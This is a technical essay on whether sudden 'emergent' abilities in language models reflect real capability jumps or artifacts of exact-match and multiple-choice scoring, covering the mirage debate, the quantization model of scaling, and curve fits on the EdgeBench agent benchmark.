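The share of heads in a single coin toss is 1 or 0, whatever the coin's bias. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses this example to explain a test's resolution. With $F$ tosses, the chance of heads can only be measured to the nearest $1/F$. Likewise, a model's single answer to an item scores 1 or 0, whatever its chance of being correct. Repeating the item doesn't help if the model always gives its most likely answer, because the answer will be the same each time.

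Scoring only a model's most likely answer hides slow improvement. Suppose an item has two possible answers, and the probability of the right one climbs from 10% to 90% as compute grows by four orders of magnitude. The most likely answer changes once, when that probability passes 50%. Accuracy on the item therefore jumps from 0% to 100% at that point, whereas repeatedly sampling answers would show the gradual rise.

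The scoring rule can also change the aggregate curve. The benchmark of ten identical gradual items had a 10–90 width of 3.2 orders of magnitude. If each item had only one wrong answer competing with the right one, deterministic scoring would make the benchmark's curve jump from 0 to 100% at $10^{24}$ FLOP.

When a benchmark score climbs slowly under deterministic scoring along a compute ladder, its items must be changing from wrong to right at different levels of compute. An analyst who treated these steps as the items' true curves would put the spread share at 100%, however slowly the underlying probabilities were changing. Some of the variation in flip points would also be due to chance, since a new seed could move them even if the items were equally hard.

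### Answers that must be right at every step

Many items ask for an answer with several steps, and exact-match scoring accepts the answer only if every step is correct. Let $L$ be the number of steps and $q$ the probability of getting a step right when the earlier steps are right. By the chain rule of probability, the whole answer is right with probability $q^L$ (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Foundations of the Scaling Law*).

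Now let the log-odds of each step rise linearly in log compute:

$$q(x) = \sigma\big((x-m)/s\big)$$

Here $m$ is the level of log compute at which a single step succeeds half the time, and $s$ is the number of orders of magnitude over which the odds of a step grow by a factor of $e$. The whole answer reaches a given probability $h$ when $q = h^{1/L}$. Solving for log compute gives

$$x_h = m - s\,\ln\!\big(h^{-1/L} - 1\big)$$

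The table applies this formula at 10%, 50% and 90%. All entries are in units of $s$, and the positions are distances from $m$.

| Steps $L$ | 10% point | Threshold (50%) | 90% point | 10–90 width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| 2 | −0.77 | 0.88 | 2.92 | 3.69 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 2.63 | 4.55 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 3.76 | 4.97 | 6.86 | 3.10 |

The width of an item's curve falls by about a quarter as the number of steps goes from one to ten, and hardly at all after that, but the threshold keeps rising. If $s$ is half an order of magnitude, the curve is 2.2 orders of magnitude wide for a one-step item and 1.5 for a hundred-step item, but it takes about 300 times as much compute to reach the threshold of the hundred-step item.

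The width stops shrinking because long answers only succeed when errors are rare. The chance of an error at each step is then close to $e^{-(x-m)/s}$, and the probability of a perfect answer is close to

$$\exp\!\big(-L\,e^{-(x-m)/s}\big) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-m-s\ln L)/s}\big)$$

The length $L$ only shifts $m$, by $s \ln L$. Making the answer ten times longer raises the curve's location by 2.3 $s$ without changing its shape. The width of this limiting curve is $s \ln(\ln 10/\ln\frac{10}{9})$, or 3.08 $s$, and no answer length makes the curve narrower than that.

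On a test with mixed answer lengths, these shifts spread out the items' difficulties. Suppose a third of the items need one step, a third need ten and a third need a hundred, and every step is equally hard. The 10–90 width of the aggregate curve is then 6.6 $s$, compared with 4.4 $s$ for a test of one-step items only. By the variance formula, with the mean of each lopsided curve as its midpoint, difficulty spread accounts for 67% of the aggregate curve's variance. This share would be zero if all the answers had the same length. Exact-match scoring therefore makes the curve of each multi-step item steeper but the curve of the whole benchmark more gradual.

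The derivation assumes that every step has the same probability of success, which isn't exactly true of real answers. If the steps need different skills, the skill the model learns last largely determines the threshold. If a model can notice and correct a mistake, the answer behaves as if it had fewer steps.

### The claim that sudden abilities come from the metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and said that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered that these sudden jumps in performance curves come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Some metrics give no credit unless a long answer is entirely right, and a tiny success rate can look like zero on a small test set.

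Their illustration starts from a model whose loss per token falls as a power law in its number of parameters $N$. The chance of getting $L$ tokens right in a row is then

$$\text{Accuracy}(N) = \exp\!\big(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\big)^{L}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

On a plot with a logarithmic axis for $N$, accuracy for long answers stays near zero and then rises steeply. Token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the answer, instead improves smoothly.

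"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. With answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped sharply as the models got larger, but scoring the same outputs by edit distance removed the jump. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as expected if an answer of $L$ tokens is correct with probability $q^L$, where $q$ is the probability of getting each token right. A small test can miss such low accuracy, since a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has an 82% chance of scoring exactly zero on 200 items.

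"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines where reported jumps occur. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that human annotators labeled emergent appeared under just two metrics: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. How much this proves depends on how common those two metrics are in BIG-Bench overall. For Google's LaMDA models, replacing the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score removed the jumps. The Brier score measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model assigns and the truth, so it changes continuously. Changing the metric could also create jumps. Networks that compress and reconstruct images improved smoothly with size, but appeared to acquire the ability suddenly when the metric counted only images reconstructed to within a fixed error.

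They were right that the choice of metric can make an ability seem absent and then present. Their formula does not show that long answers have steeper curves, though. Since $\alpha$ is negative, it can be rewritten as

$$\text{Accuracy}(N) = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c\,L^{1/|\alpha|}}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

so a longer answer only moves the curve to the right on the log axis. The 10–90 width is $1.34/|\alpha|$ orders of magnitude for every $L$. With $\alpha = -0.5$ and $c = 10^9$, for example, accuracy on one token is 37% at $10^9$ parameters, 73% at $10^{10}$ and 90% at $10^{11}$. On five tokens it is 1%, 21% and 61%. The five-token curve looks like a sudden departure from zero, but the one-token curve leaves zero in the same way at models 25 times smaller, to the left of the plot.

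Large gaps in size between the tested models make a shifted curve look even sharper. The two largest GPT-3 models in the test differ by a factor of 26 in parameters, so a steady climb between them would look like a jump.

The multiple-choice grade, by contrast, turns each item into a step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a binary benchmark score as the probability that a hidden continuous score exceeds a threshold. If the hidden score rises by $a$ per order of magnitude of compute and is the same for all items, every item changes from wrong to right at the same amount of compute. If it is normally distributed across items with a standard deviation of $d$, the benchmark takes $2.56\,d/a$ orders of magnitude of compute to climb from 10% to 90%. A discontinuous metric therefore makes the benchmark score jump only when items vary little in difficulty, which seems most likely for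 narrow tasks such as four-digit addition.

### The replies, and the dispute in 2026

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo stated their conclusion more cautiously in their paper than in public. They wrote that nothing in the paper rules out emergent abilities in language models and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. In an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Schaeffer said that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

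In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, stresses that emergent abilities are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. According to Niroula's notes on the debate, Wei also holds that arithmetic needs exact answers. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and edit distance gives credit for an answer nobody wants. This is a fair reason to care about the exact-match curve, and it is compatible with the arithmetic of $q^L$. For someone who needs all ten steps right, the threshold really is 2.6 $s$ higher. But the same arithmetic weakens Wei's point about prediction, because an evaluator who has measured $q$ in small models can estimate where the exact-match curve will start to rise.

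Another reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by Du and colleagues (2024), disputes the evidence. They tested models at intermediate points of training on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese-language exam benchmark, and compared accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. Du and colleagues concluded that continuous metrics cannot remove the tipping point. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their new definition, that an ability is emergent if models with a higher training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

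This result counts against the idea that a continuous metric always shows steady progress from the start. It is weaker evidence for a sudden change, because a logistic curve that starts at the guessing level is also flat at first and then climbs. A tipping point marks where the climb begins but doesn't determine how gradual it is. Both benchmarks also average over many items, so the result does not show the shape of any single item's curve.

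*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of a model's output, including vocabulary and word length. These measures don't depend on a pass mark, so a scoring rule is very unlikely to have caused the jumps. But they describe the text a small model writes, not its chance of solving a question. The experiments with different seeds are more relevant because whole runs in them either solve a task or fail it.

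By 2025, reviewers had mostly stopped looking for a single answer to whether emergence is real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* rejects both the view that all emergence is a mirage and the view that none is. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) says that some of the abilities on the 2022 list improve continuously under finer metrics. It also notes an argument that larger models are simply better at using the examples in a prompt and, after further training, at following instructions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if it appears suddenly under a binary metric but gradually under a finer one. For item curves, the answer depends mostly on the definition of "emergent", because the $L$-step model has both an exact-match curve and a single-step curve, with different thresholds and fairly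 similar widths.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, but there is now agreement on what would settle a particular case. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score, separating items by difficulty, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for signs of progress inside the model before the visible jump. Zhao and Ren similarly suggest giving partial credit and comparing results across seeds to tell a scoring threshold from a change in what the model has learned.

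Alpay and Alakkad (2026) tried such a comparison on nine models with 23 reasoning problems in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*. Their theory shows that requiring all $k$ separate fields of an answer to be correct raises the scale at which a model passes by up to a factor of $k^{1/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ here is a positive rate at which errors shrink. This is the same shift as in the 2023 formula. Qwen3 14B solved all six problems that asked for two numbers, and the other eight models solved none of them.

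Alpay and Alakkad describe the partial-credit score as rising smoothly where the exact score jumps, but their totals support this only modestly. Under exact match, Qwen3 14B scored 22 of 23 and the runner-up scored 11. With partial credit they scored 22 and 13, so most of the gap remained. The models also come from different developers, and the winner is smaller than some of the models it beat, so the comparison is weak evidence about the shape of a curve over training compute.

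### Multiple choice and the rival answers

Multiple-choice answers are short, so scoring doesn't depend on matching many steps exactly, but results for single items are still erratic. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this to how models spread probability over the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% on a four-way question can be right or wrong. If the other 60% is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option gets more than 40%, the model picks that one.

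The table uses a hypothetical item to show how this affects a curve. It gives the probabilities that five models, trained with increasing amounts of compute, assign to the right option and to the most probable wrong one, out of everything they might write next.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Right option | Strongest rival | Right option's share of the two | Scored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 1% | 0.5% | 67% | correct |
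| $10^{23}$ | 3% | 5% | 38% | wrong |
| $10^{24}$ | 9% | 7% | 56% | correct |
| $10^{25}$ | 20% | 26% | 43% | wrong |
| $10^{26}$ | 50% | 20% | 71% | correct |

The probability of the right option rises at every level. The competing wrong option also gains probability, because a better model puts more probability on every sensible continuation and less on irrelevant text. The item's mark therefore switches back and forth between right and wrong.

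Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested how common this is using twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five families of models, trained at many combinations of size and amount of text. One family, Pythia, had eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at eight points in training. For every item and family, they calculated how closely the item's score followed training compute at each stage of the scoring.

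The first stage is the log-probability of the right option among everything the model could write. On the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this log-probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of items. The next stage is the right option's share of the total probability of the listed options, and it had a correlation above 0.75 for only about 40% of items. Converting the shares to Brier scores made little difference, but converting them to right or wrong lowered the correlations further. This ordering of the metrics held in at least 82% of the comparisons across benchmarks, model families and summary statistics.

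These findings show a limit of the 2023 remedy that Schaeffer and two of the same coauthors worked on. The Brier score is continuous, but it depends on the wrong options as much as accuracy does, so an item's score still does not closely track compute.

Rivals also affect how steep an item can be. With two options, the right one's share of their total probability is

$$\frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{right}} + p_{\text{rival}}} = \sigma\big(\ln p_{\text{right}} - \ln p_{\text{rival}}\big)$$

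The right option's share of the probability given to the two options is a logistic function of the margin between their log-probabilities. If the right option's log-probability grows by 2 per order of magnitude of compute and the rival's stays constant, the share rises from 10% to 90% over 2.2 orders of magnitude. If the rival's grows by 1.5, the margin grows by only 0.5, and the same rise takes 8.8 orders of magnitude. A tempting wrong option that becomes more plausible with training can therefore make an item's curve gradual even when the model is learning the right answer quickly.

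Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that changes in the probabilities of wrong options do not cancel out when averaged over a benchmark. Accuracy depends on whether any single wrong option beats the right one, and the average probability of the wrong options is a poor guide to that. Random switches between right and wrong answers on separate items should still largely cancel in a score over thousands of items, which fits the fairly smooth MMLU curves that Epoch AI found. Averaging cannot remove the general drag on accuracy from wrong options that become more probable along with the right one. The probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together in the data, so it might be possible to predict each option's trend separately. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and nobody had shown that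 such predictions would hold up.

The variance formula does not apply to an item that switches back and forth between right and wrong. A logistic curve fitted to that item's marks in the table would be very shallow, so the item would enter the formula with an extremely large width. Single deterministic marks therefore make the spread share look too high for items that improve slowly and flip once, and too low for items that flip repeatedly because of rival answers.

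## Two theories of how uneven item curves average into a smooth one

Two theories explain how tasks that improve unevenly can average into a smooth curve, and they make opposite assumptions about difficulty. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that language models learn each skill abruptly, with different skills learned at widely separated amounts of training. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, presents a benchmark on which AI agents work for hours at each task, and a theory in which all tasks reach their midpoints at about the same time. Taken literally, the quantization model implies that a benchmark's spread share is close to 1, while the EdgeBench theory implies that it is close to 0.

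### Skills learned whole, in order of use

Michaud and colleagues tried to explain why a language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, following a power law, even though some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Their explanation has three parts. First, what a model learns comes in indivisible units, such as a fact or an algorithm, and the model has either learned a unit or not. Second, models learn the most useful units first, so a larger training run learns the same units as a smaller one, plus more. Third, how often each unit is needed to predict text follows a power law. They call the units quanta, after Planck's packets of energy, but this section calls them skills for clarity.

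If the skills are ranked from most to least used, the chance that a random piece of text needs skill $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\alpha = 0.4$, text needs the tenth skill 25 times less often than the first, and the hundredth about 630 times less often.

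Suppose that predicting each token depends on exactly one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on its tokens from $b$ to $a$. A model that has learned the first $n$ skills has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. The loss above the floor $a$ falls as a power law in the number of skills, although the model learns each skill in one step. The steps don't show in the average because, once $n$ is large, each new skill affects only a tiny share of the text.

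Turning the number of skills into training resources takes one more assumption. If every skill occupies the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to model size, and the loss falls as the size to the power $-\alpha$. If a model must instead see $\tau$ examples of a skill to learn it, it learns skill $k$ when its training data contain $\tau/p_k$ examples in total:

$$D_k = \frac{\tau}{p_k} = \tau\,\zeta(\alpha+1)\,k^{\alpha+1}$$

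The number of skills learned then grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, where $D$ is the amount of data, and the loss above the floor falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the derivation to a joint law in which model size and unique data together determine how many skills a model learns. An item's compute threshold would then depend on how developers split compute between a larger model and more text.

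A power law in the loss is weak evidence that networks learn separate skills one after another, because theories in which networks approximate a smooth function ever more finely also predict a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* combines the two kinds of explanation.

### How far apart the thresholds lie

The data threshold of skill $k$ is $(\alpha+1)\log_{10} k$ orders of magnitude above that of the first skill. For 500 skills and $\alpha = 0.4$, that is $1.4 \times 2.7$, or about 3.8 orders of magnitude, so the rarest skill needs about 6,000 times as much data as the most common one. If model size stays fixed, training compute is proportional to the amount of data, so the thresholds span the same range in compute. If developers enlarge the model in proportion to the data, compute grows as the square of the data, and the thresholds span 7.6 orders of magnitude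 in compute.

The width of a benchmark curve also depends on which skills the items test. Suppose two benchmarks are built on these 500 skills, and a model solves each item as soon as it learns the skill the item tests. One benchmark has a single item per skill, and the other has items drawn in proportion to how often each skill appears in text.

| Training data (first skill's threshold = 1) | Skills learned | Score, one item per skill | Score, items in proportion to use |
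|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 10 | 5 | 1% | 64% |
| 100 | 26 | 5% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 138 | 28% | 95% |
| about 6,000 | 500 | 100% | 100% |

The spread share is 1 in both cases, but the 10–90 width is 1.3 orders of magnitude with one item per skill and about 2.5 with items in proportion to how often each skill is used. With one item per skill, the score keeps accelerating until the last skill is learned, because most skills are rare and their thresholds are concentrated at the top of the range. With items in proportion to use, the score starts high and its growth slows from the beginning. Neither curve is S-shaped. The quantization model therefore explains a smooth loss curve on its own, but an S-shaped benchmark score would also require test makers to have chosen relatively few very easy and very hard items.

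### Five hundred parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that satisfies their assumptions exactly. In a parity task, the network must determine whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of bits is odd or even. The dataset has 500 such subtasks, each using three of 100 positions, and control bits that indicate which subtask applies. The subtask frequencies follow the power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples. On average, the smallest set contains less than one example of the rarest subtask, and the largest about 290.

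The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. Networks with more data or more neurons learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Varying the number of neurons gave noisier results than varying the amount of data, possibly because a network's random starting values influence which subtasks it learns.

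In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 parity tasks of two positions each. The average loss fell over a span 22.6 times as wide as the span for the median single task. By the rule of squared widths, which is only approximate here, the single-task curves would account for about 0.2% of the variance.

Both experiments show that a smooth average can consist almost entirely of staggered jumps, but not that ordinary questions behave this way. Parity is an extreme case, because knowing two of the three positions doesn't help predict the answer. By contrast, a student who knows half of the chemistry behind an exam question can usually at least rule out some of the options.

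### Rare skills that arrive early, and skills that arrive together

In the quantization model, a subtask's data threshold depends only on its frequency. In the parity experiment, the number of training steps needed for a subtask grew as its frequency to the power −0.81. Michaud and colleagues had expected −1, so rare subtasks were delayed less than the theory predicts. With the measured exponent, the 500 thresholds would spread over about 3.1 orders of magnitude of training instead of 3.8.

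The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes of the parameters, could explain much of this. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only a few times as long to learn. In a simplified model with two skills, the learning time of the rare skill grew in proportion to its rarity under plain gradient descent. Under a method that uses only the sign of each gradient, the delay stayed constant however rare the skill was. Adam, the optimizer in the parity experiment with 500 subtasks, fell in between, which fits an exponent somewhat below 1.

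An even simpler model of theirs treats learning as a competition for limited resources. If $u_i$ is the part of skill $i$ that the network has not yet learned, then at any moment

$$u_i = C^{\,p_i}$$

with the same $C$ for every skill. When the most common skill is 90% learned, one that is half as common is 68% learned, and one that is a tenth as common is 21% learned. Skills therefore follow one another in a clear sequence only if their frequencies differ greatly. Skills of similar frequency are learned side by side and more gradually.

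How slowly a skill is learned also depends on more than its frequency. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which uses the quantization model to compare network designs, calls skill $k$ learnable once the data reach $T_k/p_k$, where $T_k$ is the number of relevant examples the skill requires. On a log axis, the threshold is $\log T_k - \log p_k$. The thresholds are therefore further apart than frequency alone would suggest if rare skills also need more examples, and closer together if common skills need more. Minniti and colleagues use a similar ratio, in which the difficulty of a skill depends on what the network already knows. For example, raising a number to the eighth power is harder to learn than squaring it, but a network that can already square only needs to repeat the operation.

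Items that share a prerequisite can have similar thresholds. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on an artificial language. The language had a grammar and rules about which words could go together, so that a man could walk but a telephone could not. Once a network had learned these general rules, its performance on several narrower tasks began to improve suddenly at the same time. A benchmark whose items all depend on one such structure would have little spread in difficulty, so its score would jump, even if some items were much rarer than others in the training text.

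### The test on real text

To see whether language models learn like the parity networks, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. Across the six smaller models, average loss fell with parameter count as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model departed from this trend. At that rate, halving the loss would take more than 4,000 times as many parameters.

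If every token depended on one all-or-nothing skill, the loss on each token would fall once as models grew, and the losses across tokens would form two groups, one for learned skills and one for skills not yet learned. The loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Losses near zero were the most common and became more common in larger models, but the distribution did not have two peaks. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the correct token a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000.

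Michaud and colleagues' explanation is that most tokens depend on several skills, each of which lowers the loss a little. Borrowing from genetics, they call a token monogenic if it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on many. In effect, a polygenic item has its own small difficulty spread. With $\alpha = 0.4$, for example, an item that gets half of its improvement from the fifth skill and half from the fiftieth improves in two jumps, 1.4 orders of magnitude of data apart. With dozens of skills, its curve would look smooth. The variance formula then applies within the item, with skills in place of items.

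An item's curve can therefore be gradual even if the underlying skills are discrete. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any smooth curve can be attributed to many small skills. But if an item requires all of its skills and the scoring gives no partial credit, its score jumps once, when the model learns the last skill, however many skills there are.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might explain the gradual curves more simply. The abrupt curves are uncertain as well, because the team evaluated only one training run for each model size. Among 10 million tokens, chance differences between runs would make the loss on some appear to drop abruptly. Only several runs at each size could show whether the average loss on such a token really does.

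They also tried to check the frequencies of the skills. The exponent of 0.083 implies that use falls with rank to the power −1.083, so the thousandth skill would need about 1,800 times as much text as the first. To find skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways if it trained on them. Many groups made sense, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank to the power −1.24, which they judged compatible with the prediction because the uncertainty was at least 0.2. But the same method gave about −1.1 on the parity tasks, where the true exponent was −1.4. That error of 0.3 is larger than the 0.16 gap between the measured and predicted exponents, so the match gives the prediction little support.

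The predicted exponent also weakens the case for abrupt learning. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, models learned skills in a clear sequence mainly when skill frequencies fell steeply with rank, and then only for the first few skills. They tried exponents from −1 to −4, and the predicted value for language is near −1, where learning was smoother.

### Abrupt changes hidden in the average loss

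Looking at groups of examples is one way to reduce the noise in single tokens. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that breakthroughs happen throughout training but a single average loss hides them. Their method, POLCA, splits each change in the loss into contributions from different directions in which the parameters move, then groups the examples whose losses change together along those directions. In models trained on arithmetic and on English text, it found groups that matched recognizable new abilities.

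An abrupt change shared by many related examples is less likely to be a fluke than one in a single token. But the changes happen within a training run, so they show when one model learns something, and a model in another run might learn it earlier or later. Finding some abrupt groups also isn't enough to estimate what fraction of the text improves abruptly, which the spread share depends on.

Minniti and colleagues looked for the staircase that polygenic items should produce. They trained a network on 32 tasks, each of which combined its own parity with one shared with other tasks. On one task, the loss fell to about half a bit when the network learned the task's own parity, paused there, and then collapsed when it learned the shared one. In a more realistic test, they trained a small transformer to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346, and extracted 13 candidate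 skills from its training history. Three developed almost entirely before the first checkpoint saved after the start, and the others developed in separate periods between roughly step 250 and step 1,500. The extraction method assumes that an example either uses a skill or doesn't, but it does not force learning to be sudden, so the separate periods are evidence for the theory. However, writing out numbers follows a short list of rules, and Minniti and colleagues say they have not tested the theory on natural language or large models.

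### A benchmark measured in hours

*EdgeBench* uses 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, office work, formal mathematics and games. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours, submits its results to a hidden judge, and uses the feedback to improve them. The horizontal axis is working time, and the model's parameters stay fixed. The results therefore apply to training compute only by analogy, but the same question arises of how uneven item curves average into a smooth one.

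ByteDance ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three times on each task and recorded the best score so far on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores rose smoothly on some tasks, while on others they had long plateaus and sudden jumps. On one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions, and only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. Its largest gain came in the fifth hour, when it corrected its estimates of the masses of the source. This raised one component, worth 30% of the score, from 64 to 89 and added about 7 points to the total.

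Averaged over all 134 tasks, the scores followed a log-sigmoid, which is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the score reaches half that ceiling, and $\beta$ is the steepness. For every model, the fit accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation in the average score ($R^2 \geq 0.997$).

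Three scores are enough to solve for the three parameters. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after 2 hours, 45.7 after 4 and 49.8 after 8. These scores give a ceiling of about 54 points, a midpoint of about 50 minutes and a $\beta$ of about 1.06. The resulting curve also passes through the model's 12-hour score of 51.3. The 10–90 width is $1.91/\beta$, or 1.8 orders of magnitude of time, from about 6 minutes to 6.5 hours.

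Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted scores for the remaining 5.5 hours to within one point. The small error is less impressive because the five models' average scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth.

### Why solved parts might help solve the rest

The theory in *EdgeBench* divides each task into many small units of score, such as hidden tests or steps in a proof. A solved unit makes others easier to solve, as a working program makes later bugs easier to find. Let $x$ be the share of units solved. If every solved unit helps every unsolved unit about equally, progress is proportional to both shares:

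$$\frac{dx}{d\log t} = \beta\,x(1-x)$$

Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to solve. The resulting curve is a log-sigmoid. The theory uses the logarithm of time because it assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching required, so equal steps in difficulty multiply the time by equal factors.

One experiment supports the idea that progress builds on itself. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points in a single 12-hour run. When ByteDance split the same 12 hours into six two-hour attempts and kept the best result, the average was 36.1. The difference of about seven points must come from what the agent accumulated during the single run, since the six attempts had the same total time to benefit from luck.

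In this theory, the jumps in a single run are mostly due to chance. Units unlock at random moments, so a task with a few large units has a jagged curve in a single run even if its average over many runs is smooth. The theory resembles stochastic death in toxicology, where all animals have the same threshold, while the quantization model resembles individual tolerance, where each animal has its own.

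### The assumption of aligned midpoints

Averaging over many runs or many units removes the jaggedness but not the differences between tasks. Deriving a single log-sigmoid for the whole benchmark also requires assuming that all tasks have nearly the same midpoint and the same steepness. *EdgeBench* lists these as separate assumptions that do not follow from the rest of the theory.

If every task has the same steepness $\beta$, the growth rate of the average score depends on the mean of $x_b(1-x_b)$, where $x_b$ is the share of task $b$ that the agent has solved. This mean can be written as

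$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{b} x_b(1-x_b) = \bar x(1-\bar x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{b}(x_b-\bar x)^2$$

where $M$ is the number of tasks and $\bar x$ is the average share solved. The last term is the variance of progress between tasks. If half of the tasks are 90% solved and the other half are 10% solved, the average is 50%, and a single log-sigmoid would predict a growth rate of $0.25\,\beta$. The actual rate is $0.09\,\beta$, because the nearly finished tasks have little left to gain and the others have little to build on.

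The 134 midpoints are probably not all close together. The recorded effort of human experts averaged 57 hours per task but reached 320 hours on the largest, and the tasks range from computer games to machine-checked proofs. After 12 hours, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 43 points on the software tasks and 14 on the mathematical ones. That gap may come from different midpoints or from a lower ceiling for this model on the mathematical tasks.

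A moderate spread of midpoints would be hard to notice in the average curve. Suppose the middle 80% of midpoints covered one order of magnitude, from about 16 minutes to 2.6 hours. By the rule of squared widths, the average curve for Claude Opus 4.8 would still have a width of 1.8 if each task's curve had a width of 1.5, and the spread of midpoints would account for 31% of the squared width. *EdgeBench* acknowledges that even widely scattered midpoints could produce a smooth S-shaped average. The fitted midpoint and steepness would then describe the benchmark's mix of tasks rather than how an agent learns.

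### Five curves with similar errors

ByteDance also fitted four other curves to the same averages and measured the typical error of each in points on the 100-point scale:

| Curve | Error | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 | Solved parts help to solve the rest |
| Log-probit | 0.398 | Difficulties follow a normal distribution in log time |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 | A drive that weakens as the score rises |
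| Weibull | 0.404 | Repeated attempts that do not build on each other |
| Straight line in log time | 0.717 | Steady progress without a ceiling |

A benchmark of step-shaped tasks would produce a log-probit curve if the tasks' thresholds were normally distributed in log time. The log-probit curve's error is only 0.008 points larger than the log-sigmoid's. The data rule out the straight line, but they cannot distinguish a benchmark in which all tasks are equally hard from one in which the spread of difficulty produces the curve's entire width.

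*EdgeBench* says that fit cannot decide between the S-curves, and it prefers the log-sigmoid because of the mechanism behind it. It argues that the normally distributed log-difficulties assumed by the log-probit would arise from multiplying many independent factors, whereas an agent's progress depends on what it has already done. But an agent can build on its earlier work within every task, whatever makes some tasks harder than others, including the choices of the people who assembled the benchmark.

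Even a much better fit for the log-sigmoid would not settle the question, because any aggregate curve is compatible with every spread share. The steady drop in fitting error as ByteDance averaged over more tasks does not settle it either, because averaging smooths out staggered jumps whether they come from differences between tasks or from chance within them.

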